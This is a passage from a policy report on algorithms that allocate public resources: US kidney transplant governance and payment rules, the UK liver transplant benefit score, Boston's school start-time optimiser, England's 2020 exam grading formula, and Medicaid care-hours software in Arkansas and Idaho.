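The restructuring also gave the executive more control over the network and made some of its work slower or less open. HRSA (2026) states that it alone can direct the contractors. The committee that oversees members' conduct has met in closed session since November 2025, so the public cannot read its minutes (HRSA, 2026). Broader policy work had to wait for a new contractor to support the committees, and HRSA did not award that contract until 27 July 2026 (HRSA, 2026). In March the board could not vote because a member's death had left it with too few representatives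 of patients and donors (OPTN, 2026). By June the OPTN (2026) had reported that using several contractors had raised its operating costs.

UNOS had a financial interest in keeping the old arrangement, so its objections deserve some skepticism. But HRSA has an interest too. It supervises the network, hires its contractors and can halt its policy work, so it has many ways to influence an allocation rule without rewriting it.

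### The payment rule of July 2026

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs public health insurance for older and disabled people, influences kidney transplants through payments to hospitals. Its Increasing Organ Transplant Access Model began in July 2025 and is mandatory for the hospitals it selects. A hospital receives a score out of 100 for the number of transplants it performs, how readily it accepts organs and how long the transplanted kidneys last. If the score is above 60, the bonus is:

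(score − 60) ÷ 40 × $15,000 × number of Medicare transplants

A hospital that scores 80 and performs 100 such transplants receives $750,000. Hospitals with low scores can owe up to $2,000 per transplant.

A revised rule took effect on 1 July 2026. According to CMS's *Medicare Program; Alternative Payment Model Updates and the Increasing Organ Transplant Access* (2026), the earlier version allowed hospitals to submit a "health equity plan" on reducing disparities, but did not require one. CMS removed this option in order to comply with a presidential order against diversity programmes, and also argued that the plans used up hospitals' time. The OPTN's formula, which ranks patients for each kidney, did not change. *Trump Admin Ends Biden's Organ-Transplant-By-Race Policy* (2026), an article in the conservative magazine *The Federalist*, asserted that the earlier rule had required hospitals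 to consider race when allocating organs, but the text of the rule does not support this.

Other revisions may matter more to patients. CMS's *Increasing Organ Transplant Access Performance Year 2 Model Update* (2026) explains that the measure of how long transplanted kidneys last will now adjust for differences among patients and among donors. Without that adjustment, hospitals that accept older donors' kidneys or sicker patients would look worse than they are. Payments will also cover patients in private Medicare plans. When a Medicare patient becomes inactive on the waiting list and so cannot receive offers, the hospital must tell them within ten days and explain how to become active again.

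The adjustment corrects a technical flaw, and the notices protect patients who might otherwise spend months wrongly believing that they could receive a kidney. Removing the equity plans served a political programme. The removal will probably have little direct effect on who gets a kidney, because the plans were optional and did not affect the ranking. But hospitals have lost one prompt to look for patients they never put on the waiting list.

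### Continuous distribution on hold

The kidney committee's most ambitious reform, *continuous distribution*, has stalled. It would give each patient a single score that combines medical factors, waiting time and distance, and no group would automatically come before another. Lungs have been allocated this way since 2023. For kidneys, the score would fall gradually with distance, replacing the abrupt edge of the 250-mile circle.

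HRSA stopped the work in July 2025. It argued that the network should first deal with allocation out of sequence, so that any new policy would be based on reliable data. This concern is reasonable, because the effects of a new formula are hard to predict if staff are bypassing the old one. But committee members replied that the network could do both at once, and that continuous distribution would ease some of the problems that lead to out-of-sequence allocation. The project was still on hold in November 2025, and the committees then spent months without a support contractor.

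HRSA has not shown that the proposed formula is worse than the present one, and the delay harms some patients. A patient 251 nautical miles from the donor's hospital still normally ranks behind patients just inside the 250-nautical-mile circle, even those who have waited years less.

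## Livers in the United Kingdom: the transplant benefit score

The American kidney committee abandoned its plan to rank patients by how many years of life a transplant would add. The United Kingdom adopted much the same principle for livers in 2018. When a suitable donor dies, a computer estimates how much each patient on the national list would gain from that liver, and the patient who would gain the most normally gets the first offer. The calculation uses regression, a long-established statistical method, rather than modern AI, but it has 28 inputs, so patients and doctors can't work out a score in their heads.

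NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for donated organs, runs the scheme. Its Liver Advisory Group, made up largely of specialists, considers changes, and senior staff make the final decision. Experts therefore choose both the score's purpose and how to calculate it.

### How the score works

Before 2018, according to Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, a liver went first to the transplant centre serving the donor's area, and the centre chose a patient according to need. The British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, explains that the new scheme could have put the sickest patients first, or those likely to live longest after a transplant. The NHS chose a mixture of the two, called benefit:

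score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

Both predictions cover only the next five years. They use 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, so the ranking changes with each liver.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), a paper on the scheme's methods, describes how statisticians based the predictions on the records of 4,827 people who joined the waiting list between 2006 and 2012, and of 3,484 transplants from the same years. They could not observe how long a transplanted patient would have lived without the operation. The sickest patients tended to get livers first, so ignoring what might have happened to them without a transplant would have made waiting look safer than it was. The statisticians corrected for this by giving more weight to similar patients who were still waiting.

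The score applies only to livers from donors who died after a brain injury. These donors supplied 4,924 of the 6,623 livers transplanted in the scheme's first seven and a half years, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. When a donor dies because the heart has stopped, doctors at the local centre still choose the recipient.

### Five years at most

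Suppose that doctors knew exactly how long two patients would live.

| | Patient aged 65 | Patient aged 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 1 | 3 |
| Years of life with a transplant | 13 | 38 |
| True gain | 12 | 35 |
| Years with a transplant that the score counts | 5 | 5 |
| Gain that the score counts | 4 | 2 |

The younger patient would gain almost three times as many years but has half the score, because the calculation leaves out everything after the fifth year, when most of a young person's benefit comes.

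Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that about 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so the first half of the formula comes to roughly four and a half years for most groups. The score therefore depends mainly on how soon a patient is likely to die without a transplant, although its designers meant it to measure more than need.

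Researchers who modelled scores for 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh found a median score of 1,317 days for patients aged 60 or over and 706 for those aged 25 to 49, although the two groups' liver disease was equally severe by the usual measures. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint letter from seven patient organisations, quotes another of their findings, that some older patients who were not ill enough to qualify for the waiting list would have scored higher than many younger patients in urgent need.

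Whether the five-year limit is an error depends on the scheme's purpose. If the aim is to prevent deaths on the waiting list, treating the 65-year-old first makes sense, because the 30-year-old can probably wait for another liver. But NHS Blood and Transplant also promised more years of life from the available livers, and the limit works against that aim. The designers chose five years because they lacked data on longer periods. Extending the limit would be difficult, because few patients stay on the list for more than two years and predictions of life without a transplant are already unreliable after that.

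### Predictions that cancer prolongs life

The scheme's other fault was harder to defend. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Attia, Rowe, Harrison and colleagues (2023) added liver cancer to the records of simulated patients with chronic liver disease. This increased the model's prediction of how long they would live without a transplant. Adding a small tumour typically roughly doubled their predicted survival.

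Suppose the model expects a patient without cancer to live 500 days without a transplant and 1,600 days with one. The score is:

1,600 − 500 = 1,100

If the same patient develops a small tumour, and the prediction for life after a transplant stays the same, the score becomes:

1,600 − (500 × 2.08) = 560

The patient has a second life-threatening disease and about half the priority.

This could happen because the scheme used separate models for patients with and without cancer. The cancer model was based on only 660 complete records, mostly of people whose livers still worked fairly well. The median level of bilirubin, a waste product that builds up as the liver fails, was 21 in the cancer patients and 57 in those without cancer. There was therefore little evidence in the model's data about people with both a tumour and a badly failing liver.

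The choice of baseline year also had a large effect. In the models, survival could vary with the year a patient joined the list, but the data ended in 2012. The scheme treated anyone who joined later as if they had joined in 2006, or in 2009 if they had cancer. A companion paper of results, also called *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), tested this choice on newer data. A cancer patient came first for 3% of donors when the earliest years were used as the baseline, and for 21% when the latest year was used.

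Cancer patients made up 21% of the waiting list in these tests, but the original version of the score ranked them first for 5% of donors. In practice they received 12% of the livers, partly because centres do not always accept a liver for the patient ranked first. Attia and colleagues reported that during the scheme's first three years, excluding its pandemic suspension, cancer patients were 1.58 times as likely as others to die waiting or become too ill for a transplant.

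Transplant specialists Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues defended the scheme in a 2023 reply, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. According to a reader's comment on the post by Narayanan and colleagues, the specialists argued that young cancer patients often have more stable livers, and that cancer can return after an early transplant. These points may justify giving some cancer patients lower priority, but they do not explain why adding a tumour to an otherwise identical record should lengthen predicted survival.

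### Correcting the cancer predictions

The scheme's own monitoring committee noticed that few cancer patients were getting offers. In November 2019, 20 months after the launch, the Liver Advisory Group set up a working unit of six doctors and two statisticians to investigate. The unit ran 14 simulations of a year's donors and patients, each with a different version of the score.

The unit chose between versions partly on grounds of fairness. It rejected any version that put cancer patients first for less than 10% of donors, and any that gave them more than their share of the waiting list. The version it recommended put them first for 15% of donors. By the unit's own estimate, that version produced 3,886 years of life, compared with 4,086 under the original score, and almost the same number of deaths. The unit accepted fewer estimated years of life in return for fairer access. That judgment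 is reasonable, but Tucker would leave such judgments to elected politicians, and the unit's list of members includes no patients.

The correction also made the age problem worse. Cancer patients tend to be older, so giving them more livers left fewer for younger patients. In the simulation, people aged 17 to 49 received 131 livers, compared with the 156 they actually received that year. NHS Blood and Transplant acknowledged this effect when it recommended the change.

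The unit made its recommendation in November 2021, and the new score took effect on 4 October 2022, four and a half years after the scheme began. The pandemic caused some of the delay. When a software update in September 2019 accidentally changed which patients appeared on the list of offers, staff fixed it in eight days. Everyone could agree that the update was a mistake, but correcting the model required new data and a decision about who should lose priority.

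The *Lancet* letter cannot have caused the correction, which came five months earlier. The public argument was partly a continuation of one among insiders, since Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the letter, and Varuna Aluvihare, who co-wrote the specialists' reply, had both served on the working unit.

### Survival under the new scheme

NHS Blood and Transplant defends the scheme mainly on the grounds that it saves lives. Allen and colleagues found that in the scheme's first two years fewer people died on the waiting list, patients survived longer from the date they joined it, and survival after transplants did not get worse. Several of these researchers had helped to design or run the scheme, but waiting-list deaths are hard to misreport.

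The later figures are less impressive. NHS Blood and Transplant reports that 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list before the scheme, and 6% to 12% have since. The pandemic and changes in the supply of livers affect these numbers, so they do not isolate the effect of the score. The early gains do not isolate it either, because the scheme began sharing livers nationally at the same time. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing and a better measure of need explain much of the improvement. If so, a simpler score could have achieved much of the benefit.

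### A patient who wanted to see her score

In 2023 BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. The gap had since grown to 156 days.

Sarah Meredith, who was 31 and had a rare complication of cystic fibrosis, had been waiting two years. She had moved from Devon to Cambridge to be near the hospital. A *Financial Times* investigation that November, which Narayanan and colleagues describe, reported that she had learned by accident that a score would determine her place. Her doctors knew little about it, and officials repeatedly told her she would not understand the explanation. She found an unofficial online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon who had co-written the *Lancet* letter, and used it to see how age affected the result.

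A liver specialist told the newspaper that patients under 45 could never score high enough for priority, however ill they were. This was probably an exaggeration, because in the agency's simulation of the corrected score, people aged 17 to 49 were 31% of the patients and received 24% of the livers. But people in that group with particular diseases may still have almost no chance.

The agency's chief nurse, Olive McGowan, told the BBC that the priority had to be preventing deaths on the waiting list. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, added that helping one group "will inevitably disadvantage another group". Both points are true, but neither justifies withholding the calculation from the patients it ranks. Waiting can also seriously harm patients without killing them. In the joint letter from patient organisations, one patient who received a liver at 39 described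 waiting more than three years, during which work and a social life became impossible.

Meredith had no way to appeal, and her doctors could not override the score, so they could only look for a liver allocated without it. *NLOS*, a response from the charity PSC Support, calls the livers that local centres still allocate a "lifeline" for some people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood. The national scheme was meant to reduce local discretion, but that discretion now partly made up for the scheme's faults.

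### Why the age problem lasted longer

Experts found the cancer fault without a public campaign, and a minister would have been unlikely to spot it sooner. Insulation from political pressure did not stop them from looking for errors, but it did not ensure quick fixes. PSC Support reports that some changes to the scheme had not been implemented more than five years after specialists agreed to them, and asks for better computer systems to prevent further delays.

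In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group explained through official channels how the five-year limit would disadvantage younger patients. The designers kept the limit in 2018 and again in the 2022 revision. One likely reason is that they judged the scheme mainly by deaths, which leaves out harms such as a young person spending three years too ill to work. The experts' statistics showed the cancer fault but did not capture most of the harm to younger patients.

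Outside pressure can change this agency's rules. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026, after pressure from doctors and families, the agency announced higher priority for children who need adult donors' hearts. But a minister's order to move Meredith up the list would have been unfair to other patients, as the court order for Sarah Murnaghan was in Philadelphia. Requiring a published, reasoned answer to the 2015 objection would have been a better remedy, because the designers would have had to defend the limit before anyone's place on the list depended on it.

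### The scheme in 2026

A formal review produced draft recommendations in September 2025. They included a score based on need that takes account of quality of life, and an end to using age as an unadjusted variable. They also included a tool for calculating scores and a process for individual appeals. PSC Support wanted the appeals process introduced immediately, and pointed out that patients cannot appeal effectively unless they can see and understand their scores.

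A score based on need would not automatically help the young. If need means only the risk of dying soon, the 65-year-old in the example still goes first. Counting pain, exhaustion and lost years of work could change the order, but doctors have no well-tested way to compare these across liver diseases. Someone would also have to decide how much they should count relative to the risk of death.

In November 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant was still examining the likely effects of the recommendations, according to its *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). In July 2026, its public page, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, still described the transplant benefit score as the method in use.

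## Boston school times and English exam grades: algorithms withdrawn after protest

Parents in Boston stopped a new school timetable 15 days after they first saw it, and in 2020 English school leavers got their exam grades overturned in four days. Critics of the British liver score, by contrast, have been asking for changes for years. Boston used an optimiser, a program that searches for the arrangement with the lowest total cost, and England used a statistical formula, so neither case involved modern AI. In both places officials chose the aims, and most families learned how those aims affected them only when the results came out.

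### What Boston wanted from a new timetable

American school districts save money by staggering start times so one bus can serve several schools each morning. In 1990 Boston divided its schools into three groups, which started at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. The policy required the groups to swap times every five years, but the city never enforced this, and in 2017 most schools still had their 1990 times.

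Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) researchers who built Boston's optimiser, found in *From School Buses to Start Times* (2019) that elementary schools started later in wealthier neighbourhoods. The correlation between start time and household income was 0.78. About 74% of high school students started before 8:00, although American paediatricians recommend 8:30 or later because puberty delays sleep. WGBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017) reported that 10% of white elementary pupils started before 8:00, compared with 31% of Black pupils and 27% of Latino pupils.

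In 2016 the district began asking residents what they valued. It settled on four aims: later starts for high schools, fewer elementary pupils leaving after 4:00 pm, priority for schools with many special-needs pupils, and lower bus costs, with the savings going to classrooms. It also wanted to share the desirable start times fairly. *Defining Equity in Algorithmic Change*, by law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review, notes that the district chose these aims over another candidate, "minimizing overall change in the system".

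### How the optimiser chose start times

The MIT team first wrote a program for bus routes. It draws up several possible sets of routes for each school, because the best routes for one school are often not the best for the whole system. It then picks the combination that needs the fewest buses across the city.

The timetable program builds on this by adding up two kinds of cost:

total cost = cost of each school's start time + cost of each pair of schools' start times

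A high school that opens at 7:30 adds to the first kind. The second kind mainly reflects how hard it is for one bus to serve both schools. The program begins with any timetable, picks a few schools at random and finds the best times for them while keeping the others fixed. It repeats this until it finds no further improvement. The result is usually good but may not be the best possible.

Suppose a high school and an elementary school can share a bus if they start an hour apart. Officials assign a penalty of 6 to a 7:30 start for the high school, 3 to a 7:30 start for the elementary school and 5 to an extra bus.

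| High school starts | Elementary school starts | Extra bus | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:30 | 8:30 | No | 6 |
| 8:30 | 7:30 | No | 3 |
| 8:30 | 8:30 | Yes | 5 |

The program selects the second row, so the younger children start early. If officials raise the penalty for an early elementary start from 3 to 7, the program selects the third row and the district pays for another bus. Officials have to set this penalty themselves because the program can't determine which figure is right.

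### More equal, but earlier for small children

The School Committee unanimously approved the aims on 6 December 2017, and the district published the new times the next day. According to WBUR (2017), 105 of the city's 125 schools would change their times. The share of high school students starting before 8:00 am would fall from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils leaving after 4:00 pm from 33% to 15%. Bertsimas and his co-authors estimated that up to $18 million would go back into classrooms.

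Goodman's second article, *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), reports the district's own analysis by race. About 54% of students in each major racial group would start between 8:00 and 9:00, the hour parents like best. Under the old timetable, 39% of white students started in that hour, and they were the only group for whom it was the most common slot.

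These averages combine teenagers and elementary pupils, who fared very differently. WGBH reported that just under half of elementary pupils in every racial group would start before 8:00, up from 31% of Black pupils and 10% of white pupils. The plan removed the racial gap among elementary pupils by giving early starts to many more children of every race.

Superintendent Tommy Chang at first cited "an abundance of research" in favour of earlier elementary school start times. Within a week, he and members of the School Committee acknowledged that there was little research on starting young children so early.

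### Fifteen days in December

WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reported that 17 schools would open at least two hours earlier. It also described the Henderson School, which runs from pre-kindergarten to the end of high school and teaches children with serious medical needs alongside others. The district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile pupils and wanted high schools to start later. The Henderson qualified on both counts, but the new schedule moved its opening from 8:30 to 7:15. One three-year-old there had chronic lung disease, travelled with a nurse and needed almost two hours to get out of the house. The district suggested after-school programmes, letters to employers or a transfer, but did not offer to rerun the computer program for a single school.

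An online petition gathered nearly 9,000 signatures, according to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). More than 80 people signed up to speak against the plan at one meeting, where parents jeered Chang. On 22 December Chang withdrew the new times. In a letter included in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, Chang wrote that the plan had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

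### Who was protesting?

Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab initially sided with the protesters and co-signed a newspaper article criticising the city. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he describes how the researchers later showed him a photograph of the protest. Nearly everyone in it was white, although white families make up about 15% of the school system's population. Ito came to think the city had given up a plan that was better for most people. On this reading, well-organised parents kept an advantage they had held since 1990.

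But the NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights also opposed the plan, arguing that the change would be harder for poorer households because they have less flexibility. A single mother of five told the School Committee that she could not afford after-school care. A parent who works fixed shifts may be worse off with a school day that ends at 1:55 pm, even if richer families get the same hours. The district recognised this problem in its equity statement, but it had already ranked stability below its other aims.

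The consultation reached about 10,000 people and included 17 meetings, but Goodman faults it for asking about aims in the abstract. Participants could not see how their own school's start time would change or try different weights for the aims. Parents who favour more sleep for teenagers may change their minds when they learn that it means a 7:15 start for a six-year-old. Bertsimas and colleagues also found that fewer people answered the survey at schools with more disadvantaged pupils. Neither the survey nor the protest therefore shows what most poorer parents wanted.

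The lack of discussion explains the breadth of the opposition better than privilege does. But the withdrawal left better-off neighbourhoods with the better school times.

### School times after the protest

Boston kept the new bus routes, which took 50 buses off the road and saved up to $5 million a year. Chang later resigned, and David Scharfenberg of the Boston Globe writes in *Computers Can Solve Your Problem. You May Not Like The Answer* that the failed timetable played a part.

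Two of the MIT researchers tried a different method in San Francisco. According to UVA Darden, the business school where one of them now works, they used a rougher estimate of bus costs so that the program could produce a timetable in tens of seconds instead of 30 minutes. Officials ticked boxes in a spreadsheet to rule options in or out, then compared the results. In 2021 the district moved its 133 schools to three start times and saved nearly $5.5 million a year. A survey a year later suggested that most elementary school parents and staff approved.

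San Francisco also had advantages that Boston lacked. A state law required later starts, and the pandemic had closed the schools, so families had no current routine to defend. The interactive tools probably helped, but one city is not enough evidence to tell how much. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) uses ten San Francisco schools to study language models that help people explore such options. It likewise attributes Boston's failure to people feeling excluded.

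### English grades without exams

In March 2020 the British government cancelled A-levels, the exams that English universities use to select students. On 23 March the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, told Parliament that the distribution of grades should follow a similar pattern to other years. The regulator Ofqual, which answers to Parliament and is formally independent of ministers, had instrument independence, meaning that it had to find a method for meeting the goal the minister had set.

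Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, published with the results, explains the method in detail. Teachers estimated the grade each pupil would have received and ranked the pupils in each subject. The estimates were generous, and accepting them would have raised the share of A and A* grades from 25.2% to 37.7%. The share normally changes by about one percentage point a year. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so using the estimates would have been unfair to pupils with stricter teachers.

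Ofqual therefore had a good reason to adjust the teachers' estimated grades. But for most pupils, it set those grades aside and used only the ranking.

### A strong pupil at a weak school

For each grade, the formula predicted the share of a class that would reach it or do better:

predicted share = school's past share + r × (national prediction for this class − national prediction for past classes)

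The national predictions show how pupils with similar results in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, usually do in the subject. They let the formula adjust when a school has a stronger class than before. The number r is the proportion of pupils with usable GCSE records, either this year or in earlier years, whichever is lower.

Suppose a girl is top of a class of 20, with GCSE results in the best tenth nationally. Her 19 classmates' results are in the sixth of the ten bands, as were those of all 60 pupils who took the subject at her school in the previous three years. None of the 60 got an A*, and two got an A. Everyone has GCSE records, so r is 1. Her teachers estimate that she will get an A*.

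In an example that Ofqual gives, 36.1% of pupils in the top band get an A*, but only 0.2% of those in the sixth band. The national prediction for her class is:

(36.1 + 19 × 0.2) ÷ 20 = 2.0%

For the earlier classes it is 0.2%, so the predicted share of A* grades is:

0 + 1 × (2.0 − 0.2) = 1.8%

In a class of 20, Ofqual's rounding rule gives the top pupil an A* only if the predicted share of A*s is at least 2.5%, or half a pupil. The share here is lower, so nobody gets one. The predicted share for an A or better is about 7%, which is enough for one pupil, so she gets an A. Ofqual finally shifted the grade boundaries to meet national targets. If that leaves her grade unchanged and her university place depends on an A*, she loses the place.

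If 10% of a school's past pupils had received an A* and this year's class was as strong as earlier ones, the top two pupils in a class of 20 would get an A*. Each pupil's own GCSE results counted for only a twentieth of that class's prediction. A pupil could sit an exam in the autumn to prove the formula wrong, but that would be too late for a university course starting that term.

Ofqual defended the formula's accuracy by testing it on 2019 data. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, it put more than 90% of students within one grade of their real result. But the test assumed that teachers would rank pupils correctly, and one grade can decide a university place. Ofqual also found no evidence of bias against particular social groups, but a group's average can be right while exceptional members, like the girl in the example, get the wrong grades.

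### Why small classes escaped

Past results say little about a class of three, so Ofqual relied on teachers' estimates for small classes. It measured size by the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the total entry in the earlier years:

size = 2 ÷ (1/this year's entry + 1/past entry)

The girl's class, with 20 pupils now and 60 in the past, counts as size 30. A class with three pupils now and nine in the past counts as size 4.5. In classes below size 5, pupils received their teachers' grades. Between 5 and 15, they received a mixture of the teachers' grades and the formula's, and above 15 the formula alone determined the distribution of grades.

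Ofqual expected this exemption to favour small classes, because teachers graded generously. It could have lowered everyone else's grades to keep the national total constant, but decided this would be unfair to pupils in large classes. The effect varied by subject. About 72% of the schools and colleges entering pupils for Latin had classes small enough to receive teachers' grades, compared with 8% for psychology.

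The economist Diane Coyle points out in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* that affluent private schools often have small classes and so escaped the downgrading. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2.0 points at comprehensives, the ordinary state schools. Overall, the process lowered about 39% of the A-level grades teachers submitted, mostly by one grade, and raised about 2%.

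### Warnings before results day

Williamson announced in March that the government aimed to prevent grade inflation, and people did warn of the consequences. Coyle, however, writes that the government had not stated this aim publicly, and that statisticians might have given warnings if it had. One warning, in emails released under freedom of information law, was that relying on schools' past results created "a significant danger that inequality will be baked into the system" (John Dickens, Schools Week, 2021). The Royal Statistical Society had offered Ofqual two experts in April, but they declined to join its advisory group under the confidentiality agreement Ofqual required. The public did not see the full formula until results day.

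On 11 August the Scottish government abandoned a similar adjustment after a week of protests. England still released its adjusted A-level results on 13 August. A pupil could not appeal directly, but her school could appeal for her, mainly on the ground that someone had used the wrong data. Such an appeal would not have helped the girl in the example.

Pupils protested outside the education department, and Conservative MPs joined the criticism. On 17 August, Ofqual and the government gave way. Each pupil received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated grade (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020).

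### Who took the blame

Prime Minister Boris Johnson told pupils later that month that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, resigned, and the education department's most senior civil servant lost his job. Williamson stayed in office for another year. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs that the regulator had preferred to hold exams with social distancing, but that the minister had decided to cancel them.

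Johnson's phrase was misleading, because the formula produced nearly the result the government had asked for. The share of A and A* grades rose by only 2.4 percentage points, and Ofqual had expected small classes to push it up. As with the vaccine rota at Stanford's medical centre, the people in charge blamed a calculation for results that their own instructions had produced. Ofqual also deserves part of the blame, because it was free to publish the formula in the spring, when outsiders could have worked through a case like the girl's.

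### Grades after the reversal

| Year | How pupils in England got their A-level grades | Share of A and A* |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Exams | 25.2% |
| 2020, withdrawn | Formula | 27.6% |
| 2020, final | The higher of the teachers' grade and the formula's | 38.1% |
| 2021 | Teachers | 44.3% |
| 2022 | Exams, with generous grade boundaries | 35.9% |
| 2023 | Exams | 26.5% |

Grades took three years to return close to their old level. Someone who left school in 2023 needed better work for an A than someone who left in 2021, and an employer comparing the two may not know that. The reversal also restored the differences between generous and strict teachers, so pupils whose teachers had followed the instructions carefully were at a disadvantage.

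### Correcting an error or protecting an advantage

The size of a protest does not show whether the protesters are right. In Boston, the district could have learned more by adding a penalty for moving any school's start time by over an hour and running the program again. If the new timetable had kept most of the benefits for teenagers and poorer neighbourhoods, the protest would have exposed badly chosen weights. If every fairer timetable had required large changes in the better-off areas, and the opposition had come mainly from there, the protest would look more like residents defending an advantage. Goodman expects that more stability would have meant less equity, but it matters how much less. The district would also have needed to show actual timetables to the parents who had neither protested nor answered its survey.

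Ofqual already had 2019 test data for England with both pupils' real grades and the grades the formula would have given, so it could have counted how many top-ranked pupils at weak schools earned a better grade than the formula predicted. University results could provide a further check. Lowering students' grades was probably a mistake if they did as well in their first year as students whose teachers had given them the same grades and whose grades the formula had not changed.

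The English protesters have the stronger case that they corrected an error, because anyone can show by arithmetic that the formula could deny an A* to an outstanding pupil for reasons unrelated to her work. But the remedy was much broader than the error, since it also restored inflated grades at schools where the formula may have been right. Boston's protesters also found a clear mistake, in the treatment of the Henderson School, but it could have been corrected without keeping the old times at the other 104 schools.

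Politicians also found it easier to give way in England, where the reversal lowered nobody's grade. It made things harder for universities that had to find extra places and for later applicants who competed for the remaining ones. In Boston, teenagers who would have started school later lost most from the withdrawal, and they had known about the later start times for only two weeks.

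## American care benefits: hours and approvals set by software

England dropped its exam formula within days, but disabled people in Arkansas needed more than two years to overturn a computer program that had reduced their hours of care at home. No law stopped politicians from changing the program at any time. It lasted partly because few people understood it and the people it harmed had little influence.

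Arkansas and Idaho used formulas, not modern AI. In a newer federal pilot, private firms use AI to help review requests for medical treatment. The public knows little about these firms' systems.

### Arkansas replaces a nurse's judgment

Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, can pay an attendant to help disabled people wash, dress, eat and use the toilet. In Arkansas, a nurse used to visit each person, fill in an assessment form and decide how many hours of help to approve. In January 2016, the state's Department of Human Services began using software to make that decision. An assessor still filled in the form, but a program used about 60 of the answers to sort each person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed allowance of hours. The assessor could no longer add hours for someone whose circumstances the form did not cover.

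In a 2016 order, federal judge D.P. Marshall recorded that the department had reduced the care it had approved for Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease. Tammy Dobbs, who also has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32, or from eight hours a day to about four and a half. With fewer hours, someone who needs help to reach the toilet spends much more of the day waiting for the next visit.

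Ledgerwood and others sued in state court. They alleged that the switch to an algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43%, leaving them with too little care, according to Justia's case summary, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*.

The litigation exposed two errors in the program. The vendor had installed a version that ignored diabetes. The program also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. The department had caught neither error. Its staff struggled to explain how the program reached its results, and assessors sometimes told people only that the computer had decided.

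Researchers had published the method years earlier, but a recipient could not easily tell which answers had put her in a particular group. Nobody reading the research could have known that the vendor had left out diabetes.

A trial judge ordered the department to stop reducing the plaintiffs' hours while the case continued. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in 2017. It agreed that the plaintiffs faced irreparable harm and would probably win, and held that they did not have to go through the department's own appeals first. An internal appeal might have corrected a wrong answer on Ledgerwood's form, but it was poorly suited to deciding whether the whole system was unlawful.

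In May 2018 the trial court struck down the rule because the department had adopted it without giving the public proper notice. The court did not decide how many hours Ledgerwood needed or whether sorting people into groups was a fair way to ration care. The department could therefore try another algorithm if it gave proper notice, and it introduced one in 2019.

*Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the recipients' advocates, describes the new system as less complex. Instead of cutting hours, it classed 30% of the people on the programme as ineligible for any care. Many lost their care before they had a chance to appeal. The advocates write that they had told the state more than 20 times that this was illegal. This is one side's account, and some of these people may no longer have qualified, but the way to find out was to hear their appeals before ending their care.

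### Idaho's budgets and due process

Idaho used a formula to set a yearly care budget for each of about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. When budgets fell and families asked how the state had calculated them, officials at first said the formula was a trade secret. The families brought a class action, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, in 2012.

They relied on *due process*, the constitutional rule that a state must follow a fair procedure before it takes away something a person is entitled to. Suppose a man gets a letter saying his budget has dropped from $60,000 to $45,000. An assessor may have recorded that he can cook for himself when he can't. He can correct that mistake only if the letter tells him that the answer about cooking affected the total. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order requiring Idaho to send more informative notices.

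In 2016 the trial court went further and ruled that the formula itself violated due process because its results were arbitrary. Its developers had thrown out about two-thirds of their original records because so many were incomplete or unbelievable. The court ordered the state to test the formula regularly, improve its appeals and make sure that people who could not manage an appeal alone had help. Idaho settled the case in 2017 and agreed to develop a new system.

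The Idaho ruling is more useful than the Arkansas one for judging other allocation software. A department can satisfy the Arkansas court by properly announcing its formula, even if the formula is bad, but Idaho also had to show that its formula worked.

### Medicare pays firms for refusals

Medicare, the federal insurance for older and disabled people, has two branches. Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans and often require *prior authorization*, meaning that a doctor must get approval before treating a patient. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required it.

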